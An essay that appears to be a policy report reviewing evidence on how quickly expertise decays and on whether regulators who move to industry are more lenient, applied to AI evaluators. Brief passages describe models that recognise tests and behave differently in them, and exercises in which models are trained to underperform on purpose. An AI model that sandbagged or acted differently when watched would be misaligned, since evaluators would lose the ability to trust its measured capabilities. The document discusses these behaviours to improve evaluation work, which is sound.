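The faster technical knowledge goes out of date, the stronger the case for exchanging staff with industry. Management writers often quote a half-life of five years for a skill, or two and a half in technology, which seems to support that case.

### The five-year half-life

*Reskilling in the Age of AI*, by Tamayo, Doumi and colleagues (Harvard Business Review, 2023), gives two figures for the average half-life of skills. The consulting firm BCG, which worked on the same project, states them as "less than five years—and half that in some tech fields". The project's researchers interviewed leaders at almost 40 organisations about retraining. Such interviews can show how companies retrain people, but not how fast a skill loses its value.

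The five-year figure had been circulating for at least a decade by then. The World Economic Forum's *Skill, re-skill and re-skill again* (2017) introduces it with an "if" and cites no source. In 2025, Gallagher, an insurance broker, credited it to *A New Culture of Learning*, a 2011 book co-written by John Seely Brown, a former chief scientist of Xerox. But Gallagher's endnote cites a 2020 Adobe article instead of the book and gives no separate source for the shorter figure in technology.

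Brown helped to spread the claim. In *Cultivating the Entrepreneurial Learner in the 21st Century* (2015), the written version of a 2012 talk, he told educators to expect a half-life of about five years for "many skills", and gave no source there. A year after the talk, in TD Magazine's *John Seely Brown* (2013), he applied the figure to "a given skill" and mentioned his book. BCG applies it to the average skill. The claim has broadened with repetition, but nobody in this chain after Brown seems to have added a measurement.

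The idea that knowledge has a half-life goes back to the economist Fritz Machlup, who wrote about it in 1962. By one estimate from that era, the half-life of an engineering degree fell from 35 years in 1930 to about 10 in 1960.

Taken literally, a half-life of five years means a skill loses about 13 percent of its value every year, and a half-life of two and a half years means it loses about 24 percent. But there is no reason to expect skills to lose value at a constant rate, as radioactive atoms decay. A programming language can keep its value for fifteen years and then lose most of it in three. It is also unclear whether the half-life measures what employers will pay for a skill, how useful the skill is at work, or how much of what a person once learned is still true.

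### Counting skills in job advertisements

Changes in the skills employers ask for are a better measure of how fast expertise goes out of date. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compares about 22.7 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. Burning Glass Technologies, a data firm, had collected the advertisements from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites and extracted a list of required skills from each. The average advertisement listed nine skills, and the whole collection contained about 15,000 different ones.

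The economists counted a skill as new if at least 1,000 advertisements asked for it in 2019 and it had been absent or at least 20 times rarer in 2007. They counted a skill as old if at least 1,000 advertisements asked for it in 2007 and it had since vanished or become at most a fifth as common. They compared advertisements by the same employer for the same occupation in the same city, so a change in who was advertising wouldn't be mistaken for a change in the work.

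By 2019 about 29 percent of job advertisements asked for at least one new skill. The figure was 47 percent in computing and mathematical jobs and below 20 percent in education, law and social services. About 16 percent of the computing and mathematical advertisements from 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash or the page-layout program QuarkXPress.

This is hard to reconcile with the popular claim about the half-life of skills. If demand for a typical skill halved every five years, it would fall to 19 percent of its starting level in twelve years, low enough for Deming and Noray to call the skill obsolete. If demand halved every two and a half years, it would fall below 4 percent. Almost every computing job advertisement from 2007 would then have listed an obsolete skill, but about five in six listed none.

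The method misses some change. An employer who wrote "machine learning" in 2007 and again in 2019 was asking for quite different techniques. Deming and Noray also warn that they may understate change in licensed professions such as medicine, where employers don't need to list the latest methods because they can assume new graduates have learned them. Still, the figures suggest that people in computing fall behind mainly because they don't learn new things, and less because what they already know has become useless.

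Experienced technical workers also need to learn new skills. Around 41 percent of job advertisements in computing and engineering asked for a new skill, whether the job was for a beginner or for someone with at least twelve years' experience. In other fields, the share fell from 29 percent for beginners to 24 percent for people with four or more years' experience.

Deming and Noray also scored each occupation on how much its skills had changed. For each skill, they calculated the difference between the share of advertisements that listed it in 2007 and the share in 2019. They then added up the differences, ignoring whether each was a rise or a fall. Suppose 60 percent of advertisements for programmers asked for one language in 2007 and 20 percent did in 2019, while a second language rose from 10 percent to 70 percent and teamwork stayed at 50 percent. The differences are 0.4, 0.6 and zero,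 so the score is 1.0. Real occupations involve far more skills, and the average score was 3.01. Computer occupations scored highest at 4.8, engineers scored about 3.8, and school teachers scored 1.6.

### A race between learning and obsolescence

A worker's value depends on what she learns as well as on what she loses, and Deming and Noray put both into a simple model:

earnings in year *t* = *w* × [*H* + (*t* − 1)*a*] × (1 − Δ)^(*t* − 1)

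Here *w* is the career's basic wage, *H* is what the worker learned in school and *a* is what she learns in each year of work. Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. The quantity in square brackets grows as she learns, and the last term shrinks as the job changes.

The table applies the formula to a hypothetical worker who starts with 100 units of skill. She learns 10 units a year in the second and third columns and nothing in the last.

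| Years worked | 2% of tasks new each year | 5% new each year | 5% new, no learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 136 | 116 | 77 |
| 10 | 163 | 120 | 60 |
| 20 | 200 | 108 | 36 |

Her value keeps rising for twenty years in the slow-changing career. In the fast-changing one it peaks and then falls, but after twenty years she is still slightly more useful than when she started. The popular half-life describes only the last column, in which a person stops learning. For an agency, the model suggests that an official's years away from industry matter less than whether she kept learning during them.

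The model predicts that graduates in fast-changing subjects will start with a large pay advantage and lose some of it. Deming and Noray tested this on US census survey data for 2009 to 2017. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45 percent more than graduates in most other subjects early in their careers, but 33 percent more by age 50. The advantage for business graduates fell from about 38 percent to 20 percent. Over the same ages, the relative pay of graduates in the physical, life and social sciences rose.

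The job mattered more than the degree. People with other degrees who worked in computing or engineering started with a premium of nearly 40 percent, which halved within a decade. Computer science and engineering graduates who worked in other fields saw their advantage grow.

Earlier decades fit the pattern too. Using old newspaper advertisements, Deming and Noray found that technical jobs changed unusually fast in the 1980s, when personal computers arrived. After allowing for other differences, young technical workers earned hardly any more than older ones in the mid-1970s, but 24 percent more in the mid-1980s. By the late 1990s, when change had slowed, the gap had fallen to 8 percent.

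In an earlier version of the research, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, Deming and Noray (2018) reported that the return to applied technical degrees fell by more than half in the first ten years of work. The published article's comparison of degrees shows a decline of about a quarter over a much longer period.

### What wages can't show

Earnings rose with age in every subject, and only the lead over other graduates shrank. The shrinking lead doesn't mean that a 50-year-old engineer is worse at engineering than she was at 25, because pay also depends on how many other people have the skill and on what else employers could buy. If universities start teaching a new method to everyone, a veteran who knows it well may lose her premium.

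People in the data also change jobs as they age. About 59 percent of computer science and engineering graduates worked in those fields at 26, compared with 41 percent at 50. Moves into management outside technical fields account for most of the difference. In a separate survey, people who scored well on an aptitude test were more likely than others to work in technical jobs at 23, but most of that gap had closed by 34. In Deming and Noray's model, quick learners leave for careers that change more slowly because what they learn there builds up for longer. So the older people still doing technical work aren't representative of those who started in it, and comparing their pay with that of younger workers can exaggerate how much any one person's skills have declined.

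The collapse of Adobe Flash shows even more clearly how little wages can reveal. Flash was a popular set of tools for making online games, advertisements and animations, and learning it took months or even years. In April 2010 Steve Jobs announced that Apple's phones and tablets would not support it. Horton and Tambe (2020), in *The Death of a Technical Skill*, studied the effects on a large website where employers hire freelancers. Using records of each worker's applications, hours and pay, they compared 1,871 people who had worked with Flash before the announcement with similar workers who had specialised in other skills.

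Wages were a poor guide to the prospects of Flash as a skill. Advertisements for Flash work fell by more than 80 percent between 2010 and 2015, but the average hourly wage didn't fall, and employers didn't get more applications per job. Developers had expected the decline and moved to other technologies while Flash work was still fairly plentiful, and newcomers stopped learning it. The flow of people out of Flash peaked only about five months after the announcement.

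The average combines a slight rise in pay for younger workers with a loss of both pay and hours for older ones. In the 2025 version of *The death of a technical skill*, Horton and Tambe explain that developers value a job partly for what it will teach them. Once Flash had no future, Flash jobs no longer offered this benefit, and people with long careers ahead of them had the most reason to leave. A technology in decline therefore ends up with fewer and older specialists. Horton and Tambe suggest that employers with old systems might do well to hire them.

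An agency could drift into the same position without noticing, because its pay bill and number of vacancies might look normal. If its methods fall behind, the staff with the best job prospects elsewhere will leave first, and those who remain may be the least inclined to change. But some old knowledge is worth more to a regulator than to the market. A bank supervisor who understands a thirty-year-old payment system is valuable for as long as banks run it, even if no bank is building another.

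### Skills that fade without practice

Skill loss from disuse is easier to measure than obsolescence, because researchers can test people before and after a break. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Winfred Arthur and three co-authors combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a task and then stopped practising it. They expressed each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The average loss was about 0.1 standard deviations less than a day after training and 1.4 after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person tested after more than a year did worse than about 92 percent of people had done when they finished training.

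According to a summary of this research in *Forgetting*, people lost cognitive skills faster than physical ones, by close to half a standard deviation. They also lost accuracy faster than speed. An evaluator who returns to a test after a year might therefore run it at almost the old pace but make more mistakes. But most of the experiments involved people who had only recently learned a task, often in a laboratory. Someone who has tested models for five years has practised far more and would probably forget less.

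Surgeons are closer to the kind of expert an agency employs. In *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation* (2014), Jason Hockenberry and Lorens Helmchen studied 188 surgeons who performed 56,315 heart bypass operations in Pennsylvania between 2006 and 2010. Each extra day since the surgeon had last operated raised the patient's risk of dying in hospital by up to 0.067 percentage points, or about 2.4 percent of the usual risk.

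Surgeons can choose when to take a holiday and which patients to see first when they return, which could bias the comparison. Hockenberry and Helmchen therefore looked separately at emergency patients of surgeons who operated often, because surgeons can't schedule emergencies around their breaks. The effect was larger for these patients, with each day away raising the risk of death by 0.398 percentage points, or 11.4 percent of the usual risk. Treatment also cost less after a break. The economists' explanation is that surgeons who had been away were less likely to spot and treat dangerous complications.

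These figures can't be extrapolated to long absences, because at 0.067 points a day, a surgeon returning after a year would lose an extra 24 patients in every hundred, which is absurd. The study shows that even very experienced people can become less alert within days, but they may regain most of that alertness just as quickly. The part of the surgeon's skill that seems to suffer is also the part most like an evaluator's, since evaluators spend much of their time looking for signs of trouble that nobody has told them to expect.

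The best evidence on breaks of a year or more comes from Greek schools. *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis, 2022) compares the exam results of students whose teachers had waited different lengths of time for a post. People who are out of work are often less capable to begin with, which makes it hard to tell whether the gap harmed their skills. But the Greek state assigned teachers to posts from waiting lists, so the length of a teacher's wait depended partly on chance.

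Each extra year a teacher spent without a formal teaching job lowered their students' test scores by 0.05 standard deviations. From this the economists estimated that teachers lost 4.3 percent of their skill for each year out of work and gained 6.8 percent for each year employed. Some teachers may have given private lessons while they waited for a job, in which case a complete break from teaching would erode skill faster.

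School teaching is among the slowest-changing professions in Deming and Noray's data, so the Greek estimate probably reflects disuse, with little obsolescence. A loss of 4.3 percent a year implies a half-life of almost 16 years, about three times the popular figure. The estimate also suggests that a year of practice can more than make up for a year without it. An AI researcher who moves to a desk job would perhaps lose skill through disuse at a similar rate, and her knowledge would also go out of date as the field advanced, but nobody has measured the two losses together.

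### Habits from the first years

An official's standards can also be out of date, even when her knowledge is current and she practises every day. US patent examiners decide whether an invention is new and inventive enough to deserve a patent, and the patent office has been more generous in some periods than in others as its leaders and priorities have changed. In *Patent Office Cohorts* (2016), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found signs that examiners who joined in a generous period stayed generous.

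One study followed individual patent examiners over several years and compared those hired at different times who were now deciding applications under the same rules. Examiners' grant rates continued to reflect the office's attitude in the year it hired them. Those hired when the office granted patents freely kept granting more after it became stricter, and those hired in stricter times stayed stricter.

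Patent examiners seem to learn early in their careers what a good enough application looks like, and later instructions change that standard only in part. Disuse or ignorance of the field is unlikely to explain this, since examiners read about new technology every working day. Not every such habit is a fault, because an examiner trained in a strict period may protect an agency that has become lax. But because these habits persist, technical courses alone won't bring a long-serving expert up to date.

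AI evaluators have had several chances to form such habits. Someone who learned the work in 2023 may have got used to judging a model by its answers to a fixed list of questions and assuming that it behaves the same in tests as elsewhere. AISI's model transparency team now studies models that can recognise a test and behave differently in it. An evaluator could read all of that team's papers and still be too easily reassured when a model passes.

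### How quickly AI tests wear out

Evaluators' tests go out of date much faster than any skill in these studies. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, and contains research-level problems. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated after 14 months, meaning that evaluators could no longer use it to tell the best models apart.

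AISI's tests of hacking ability went out of date even faster. The institute builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can break into them without help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (AISI, 2026) reports that by the start of December, eight months later, both OpenAI models had broken into the institute's most difficult network in every completed run. AISI had hardened that network and left no deliberate way in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into it.

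Evaluators' expertise may last longer than the eight months that a test does. A test stops being useful when models become good enough to pass it, whereas an evaluator's expertise is out of date when she can no longer design the next test or interpret its results. Building a test that models later pass is good practice for both tasks.

AISI's December report shows that its testers' skills were still useful after models had beaten their test. The testers recognised and reported that a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended. They also noted that nobody had defended the network during the runs, so adding defenders is an obvious way to make the next test harder. The beaten test still produced useful information, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was only $168, and cost affects how many people could mount such an attack.

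The opposite case, in which a test looks current because the evaluator's methods are out of date, is more dangerous. Suppose an evaluator gives a model one attempt at each task and no tools, as was once normal, and it succeeds 10 percent of the time. A real attacker could let it try ten times, which would raise the chance of at least one success to about 65 percent if the attempts were independent. Better tools or instructions might raise it further. The evaluator would report a low score and see no reason to replace the test.

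Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, and the technique used can make a large difference. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, reviewed methods such as better prompting and giving models tools. Most improved results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. An evaluator unaware of one of these methods could underestimate a model by as much as if she had tested a smaller one.

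The tools of the job are also changing. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, which closed in June 2026, requires every applicant to be able to "build, supervise and orchestrate AI agents" while checking the quality of the agents' work. This would almost certainly count as a new skill by Deming and Noray's definition. Some longer-established specialisms, such as experience with methods for examining a model's internal workings, are only an advantage.

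### Lasting and perishable skills

In the same advertisement, the AI Security Institute asks for abilities that an employer could have wanted in 1990, such as designing experiments, finding the flaws in an argument and not getting lost in dead ends. An evaluator's expertise combines skills like these, which lose value slowly, with others that may need replacing every year.

Statistics, experimental design and investigation are lasting skills. A statistician knows that a model with a true success rate of only 40 percent would still succeed in three attempts out of three about 6 percent of the time, and that calculation will be just as correct in 2040. A reviewer needs no recent training to ask what happened to the patients who dropped out of a drug trial, nor does an engineer to ask whether an aircraft's software has changed since the company described it.

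The perishable skills include elicitation, knowing how current models behave, and using this year's software. Deming and Noray provide some support for this division. They found that requirements for specific software accounted for about a third of the change in job advertisements. Their list of obsolete skills includes many product names, but also some broader skills, such as analogue design, so skills that aren't tied to a product can become obsolete too.

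A lasting skill, meaning one that is slow to become obsolete, can still fade through disuse. Drug reviewers could lose skills this way if their AI assistant does the analysis for them, and so could evaluators who supervise AI agents. AISI requires recruits to verify the agents' work, which assumes that they could do at least some of it themselves.

Evaluators need both statistical skill and current knowledge of elicitation methods, because neither makes up for the lack of the other. An excellent statistician with outdated elicitation methods could run a test a thousand times and report a score of 10 percent with a narrow margin of error, even though the model might be capable of 65 percent. A recent recruit from an AI company might draw out that ability at once but then announce a trend from three runs, which are too few to support one.

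Skills that go out of date quickly may also be quicker to replace. Many Flash developers moved to other technologies within months, and the move was easiest for those who were younger, less specialised or already had a second skill. Horton and Tambe found, however, that experience with Flash carried over only partly to other work. If evaluation is similar, an agency could hire people for their lasting skills and renew the rest through regular hands-on work or short placements elsewhere, without replacing the people. If only newcomers have skills that are current enough, fixed-term posts make more sense.

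### Measuring evaluators directly

All of this evidence comes from other occupations, and most of it measures something other than competence. A direct study would give evaluators similar tasks with known answers every six months and record how well they did. Researchers can create these tasks by training a model to hide an ability or to misbehave in particular circumstances, then seeing whether an evaluator finds the problem in two days. AISI has run exercises of this type, in which one team tries to catch models that another team has trained to underperform on purpose.

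Each round should include some problems that the methods of two years earlier could solve and some that require recent ones. If an evaluator got worse at both, the likely cause would be disuse, but if she got worse only at the newer ones, it would be obsolescence. The researchers would have to write new problems of equal difficulty for every round, or people would improve by remembering the last set. They should also run some tasks with AI agents and some without, since an evaluator's own skill could decline for years while better agents kept her results steady.

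Following the same people as they change roles would be a better way to measure how fast expertise goes out of date than comparing agency staff with people at AI companies, because those two groups also differ in pay, ambition and access to models. If an agency had to move some of its technical staff into policy work for a year, it could choose them by lot from among the volunteers. Comparing the volunteers who moved with those who stayed would then show how much expertise people lose in a year away from technical work.

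The main difficulty is recruiting enough people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation, a simple trial needs about 64 people in each group, and to detect a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation it needs nearly 400. The EU AI Office's whole enforcement unit is smaller than one such group. Several governments and private testing firms would have to run the study together and test each person several times to get more information from a small group. They would also have to promise not to use anyone's scores in decisions about pay or promotion, because otherwise the people most worried about their skills would be the least likely to take part.

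## Whether ties to industry make regulators more lenient

Researchers can test both hypotheses about the revolving door against officials' decisions. If the quid pro quo hypothesis is right, officials who later leave for industry should be more lenient toward their future employers, particularly just before they leave and in years when firms are hiring. If the schooling hypothesis is right, officials whom industry later hires should be stricter or more accurate than colleagues who stay.

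An inspector might be the most rigorous in her office and still be lenient with the one bank she hopes to join. Some researchers have measured how officials treat a particular future employer, while others have measured how strict officials are in general, which explains much of the disagreement in their results.

Regulators who come from industry might be more lenient toward their former colleagues, or they might catch more problems because they know where firms hide them.

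### What counts of job moves leave out

Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) looked up the later careers of 55 FDA medical reviewers who had assessed cancer drugs between 2001 and 2010. Fifteen of them went on to work or consult for the drug industry, according to Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (2025). Genevieve Kanter and Daniel Carpenter (2023) counted moves to and from industry among political appointees at the US health department, which includes the FDA. About a third of those who served between 2004 and 2020 left for industry, and about 15 percent had come straight from it.

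Neither count measures leniency. Drug companies might have hired the 15 reviewers for their rigour, for their helpfulness, or because few other employers need someone who can critically assess a cancer trial. To test for leniency, a researcher would have to compare their decisions with those of reviewers who stayed, and check whether those who left had treated their future employers differently. Fifty-five people working in teams on a limited number of drugs would provide very little evidence.

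Counts of former regulators in top corporate jobs can also direct attention to the wrong agency, because an agency can depend heavily on a firm even if its staff never go on to run one. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that 65 directors and executive officers of S&P 500 companies came from the Federal Reserve, but few or none came from the Federal Aviation Administration. Yet the FAA delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing.

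### Patent examiners and their future employers

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office, because its records show who decided each application and researchers can trace where that person later worked. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about a million applications from 2001 to 2015 with the examiners who decided them and with official lists of licensed patent practitioners. About 1,000 examiners left to become practitioners in those years, according to Chicago Booth. Nearly all joined law firms, which file applications for inventors. The cover page of the office's letters names both the examiner and the law firm, so each side knows who the other is.

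Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same patent examiner treated different firms. After adjusting for some firms' higher success rates with all examiners, they found that examiners granted patents to the firm that later hired them about 8.5 percentage points more often than to other firms. The average grant rate was 63 percent. Examiners couldn't have produced this gap by picking easy cases, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist group.

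Even so, the leniency might not be a favour, because an examiner who saw excellent applications from one firm might grant them and then decide she would like to work there. Three other results make this explanation less likely. Examiners were more generous, by about 5 points, to firms in the same postal district as the one that hired them, as they might be if they wanted to please several local employers. They favoured their future employers by 16 points in years of strong private job growth, but by only 7.4 points in weak years. Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where people often look for work, while those who stayed showed no such preference.

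Happy memories could also explain the university result. In another study that Chicago Booth describes, credit analysts gave higher ratings to municipal borrowers from the state where they grew up, especially if the analysts had since moved away, and the researchers attributed this to happy memories. But examiners who stayed at the patent office presumably had happy memories too, and these had no visible effect on their decisions.

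The favoured patents also looked weaker. Later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often than others, and citations are a common but rough measure of an invention's importance. Examiners demanded fewer restrictions on them too. During examination, applicants usually add about 65 qualifying words to their broadest claim, which narrows what the patent covers, but firms that later hired the examiner added 12 to 14 fewer words.

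The examiners who left seem to have done slightly better work than their colleagues on applications from everyone else. The patents they granted in those cases received 6 to 9 percent more citations. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to read much into this, but one would expect it of good examiners with one weakness.

In a brief for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann argue that an examiner can grant a law firm a patent and still show that she understood the patent's flaws, which tells the firm that she is clever. This would explain the finding, even though a firm has little reason to hire a poor examiner just because she was lenient.

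Patent examiners have unusual freedom. A supervisor must sign off on each decision, but supervisors have their own cases, and sending work back slows the output the office rewards them for. Tabakovic and Wollmann call this approval mostly a "rubber stamp". They don't claim that examiners and firms made deals, since the figures would look the same if examiners just tried not to annoy possible employers. Their data also can't show whether the hope of a law-firm job makes examiners work harder on everything else, a benefit that might outweigh the harm.

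### Lawyers at the SEC

Lawyers who left the SEC show almost the opposite pattern. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent eventually left for private law firms. The study measured each lawyer's aggressiveness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

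In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms had won larger sums than those who did not, but the two groups did not differ in how often their cases involved criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The contrast was sharper for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Moving from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile on this specialisation was associated with 28 percent higher damages, and with increases of about 7 percent in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive. The specialist firms may simply have hired the ablest lawyers, but the lawyers they hired had still been tough in enforcement.

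This doesn't show how officials behave when they must judge the company they hope to join. Law firms don't pay their clients' penalties, so an SEC lawyer who wins a large settlement costs the firm she later joins nothing. She may even create business for it by frightening other companies into hiring better lawyers.

deHaan and colleagues also found hints of favouritism where contacts might matter most. On some measures, lawyers who left for specialist firms had been less aggressive if they worked in Washington, close to the agency's senior officials, or if the firm already employed many SEC alumni.

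The jobs SEC lawyers take after leaving the agency raise a similar doubt. According to ProMarket, they don't move to law firms that specialise in suing companies on behalf of shareholders. That work requires many of the same skills as SEC enforcement and can pay as well as defending companies. If employers wanted only skill at proving fraud, both kinds of firm should compete for SEC lawyers. Defence firms may also be paying for knowledge of how SEC staff think, or for people those staff will listen to.

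The biggest gap in the evidence is in cases the SEC never brought, because it doesn't publish the names of people it investigated but didn't charge. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project on Government Oversight, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this gap by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which a lawyer would struggle to drop quietly. They found no difference, but the test is indirect.

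Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, called the study creative but thought its limitations "too great to allow for meaningful conclusions". This criticism seems harsh as a judgment of the narrow finding about accounting cases already in court, but fair as a warning against applying that finding to the whole SEC.

### Bank regulators and the firms that hire them

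Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used their data on bank regulators' careers to test the two hypotheses. They reasoned that if banks reward leniency, fewer regulators should move to the private sector when and where their agency is strict. They measured strictness by the most severe public orders that federal agencies issued to banks in each state and year, such as orders to stop an unsafe practice.

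When enforcement was heavy, more people left regulation for the private sector, the reverse of what quid pro quo predicts, and even more people joined. Lucca and colleagues think newcomers may arrive to learn the new rules, while experienced staff leave because banks will pay for people who know them.

But the data don't link individual regulators to the banks they supervised. If an agency in one state issued twenty harsh orders and local banks then hired the five examiners who had argued against them, the figures would show strict enforcement followed by departures, as the schooling hypothesis predicts. Banks in trouble with a regulator also need people who understand it, regardless of what those people did in their old jobs. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve" and say it can't rule out favours at the level of individual banks.

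Even if banks hire the strictest regulators, the public doesn't necessarily benefit. Seru told Chicago Booth that banks could be hiring away the most capable regulators to weaken oversight, though he added that companies also just want good people. An agency could lose its best staff this way even if none of them had been lenient.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), by Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster, examined financial firms that appointed former regulators as executives or directors between 2001 and 2015. On the day a firm announced such an appointment, its share price rose an average of 0.6 percent compared with the rest of the industry. Investors might have expected the agency to favour the firm, or the former regulator to run it more safely.

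The firms became safer. In the quarter after the appointment, firm-specific swings in share price shrank by about 7.5 percent of their usual size. The firms also reduced their borrowing. Neither change followed when they hired executives with no regulatory experience, or people from an agency that didn't regulate them. This favours the schooling hypothesis, although a regulator may already have been pressing the firm to take fewer risks, and the firm might then have become safer without the appointment.

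Shive and Forster found little sign that firms received lower fines or less enforcement in the two years before and after an appointment. However, they could see only public penalties, and bank examiners do much of their work in private. Examiners give each bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5. A 2 usually leads to informal, unpublished requests, while a 3 often leads to a public order. Giving a bank a 2 when it deserved a 3 would be a valuable favour, and the bank would appear in their data as a firm with no penalties. They conclude only that if quid pro quo happens, it "is not flagrant".

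### Agency heads and government contracts

Studies that cover many agencies give broader results but show even less about how officials treated particular firms. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, traced the careers of people who headed 50 US federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. (The paper gives their number as both roughly 500 and 1,338.) About 69 percent had worked in the private sector before their appointment, and 64 percent went there afterwards.

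Agencies took 53 percent more enforcement actions a year under revolving-door heads than under other heads, and the penalties were worth 486 percent more. Both figures account for differences between agencies and between years. Revolving-door heads also issued more new rules, and were 45 to 60 percent more likely to oversee rules that were more complex than average, judged by length and by the frequency of words such as "must" and "if".

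These results are evidence against the view that revolving-door agency heads do nothing. But a few very large settlements can make up most of the total fines, and an agency head may collect penalties from investigations that a predecessor opened. The complex rules fit two explanations equally well, that regulators create demand for their own expertise and that able people get more done. Duchin and Wang accept both.

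A later summary, *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025), defines a revolving-door head as someone who worked in the private sector for more than six months both before and after running the agency. The study therefore can't separate what these heads brought with them from what they hoped to get later. The definition can also include people whose private jobs were outside the industries the agency supervises.

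Emery and Faccio studied what firms gain from hiring former officials. They examined 420,153 people in senior posts at 12,869 firms and found that half the firms employed at least one person who had worked at a US executive agency. After a firm appointed someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, its yearly chance of winning a contract from that agency was 74 to 87 percent higher than three or more years before the appointment.

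A firm's chance of a contract was also 75 percent higher in the year before the appointment, when the official might still have been in a position to help. Quid pro quo would explain this, and it has happened. Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official, went to prison for inflating the price of a deal with Boeing, her future employer. But Emery and Faccio couldn't link the general pattern to the most powerful officials, who would have had the most to offer. Some firms may also have hired an official to help carry out a contract they had already won.

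Firms did not win more contracts after appointing someone who had left the agency more than two years earlier. This is one of the few direct signs of how quickly a former official's value to a firm fades, though the official's contacts, rather than their knowledge, may have gone out of date.

The public paid for part of the firms' gains. After appointing a former official, firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and the resulting price increases were 24 percent larger. Most of this happened in simple contracts, where unexpected technical problems are a less convincing reason to renegotiate. A former official's knowledge can evidently help a firm at the government's expense, but a study of purchasing can't show whether the official had been a lenient supervisor.

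Other research has found leniency before regulators move to industry. Emery and Faccio cite a study of US state insurance commissioners, 38 percent of whom joined the industry after their terms. It found that financial oversight was more lenient before these moves. Duchin and Wang cite a study in which firms got faster approvals shortly before hiring officials from the agriculture department. A study of salaries held below a legal threshold also points towards leniency.

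### Two studies of credit analysts

Credit-rating agencies are private companies, but their work is much like a regulator's because they judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and many investors rely on those judgments. Their analysts often leave for the firms they rate or for investment banks. In *The Job Rating Game* (2019), a summary of her research published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the economist Elisabeth Kempf quotes former congressman Barney Frank, who said that criticising a firm and then hoping it hires you "goes against what we know about human nature".

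Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found some support for Frank in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016). They compared analysts' ratings of their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, analysts rated their future employers too highly by 0.18 to 0.23 of a notch, according to Chicago Booth. A notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+, so this is equivalent to about one analyst in five raising the rating by a full step. The researchers found no inflation in the same analysts' ratings of other firms.

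Kempf followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate ones, whose ratings needed less correction later. Kempf also found some evidence that analysts did better work when banks were hiring more. Patent examiners, by contrast, became more lenient towards their future employers when jobs were plentiful.

The two studies differ mainly in which ratings they compare. Cornaggia and colleagues look at how an analyst rated the company she later joined, while Kempf's main result covers all of an analyst's ratings. Suppose an analyst's ratings are usually wrong by 0.8 of a notch and her colleagues' by 1.0. Five of her hundred ratings are of her future employer, and those are wrong by 1.2. Her average error is 0.82, so she is still more accurate overall than her colleagues, even though she is biased towards her future employer.

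Kempf's own results include some evidence of leniency towards future employers. ProMarket reports that analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities became less accurate in their last year at Moody's. Emery and Faccio add that, in Kempf's data, leniency towards a bank made an analyst more likely to get a job there. However, Kempf had few examples of analysts rating the bank they were about to join. Kempf also told Chicago Booth that the benefits of analysts moving to banks might outweigh the harms.

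Whether investors gain overall depends on which borrowers received the few worse ratings. If each rating carries equal weight, investors gain more from 95 better ratings than they lose from five worse ones, but a single bad rating of a very large borrower could reverse that.

### Officials who come from industry

Evidence on people who enter agencies from industry is more limited. deHaan and colleagues had career histories for a smaller set of SEC lawyers and found no systematic difference between those who had come from private law firms and the rest. With only 195 lawyer-case pairings, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

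Research on the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, has produced contradictory results. William Gormley found in 1979 that appointing commissioners from the industry made decisions in its favour more likely. Jeffrey Cohen followed commissioners over time and concluded in 1986 that their industry background mattered little. As Lucca and colleagues note, commissioners who went on to work in the industry voted in its favour more often in their final year, which suggests that the prospect of leaving mattered more than their background.

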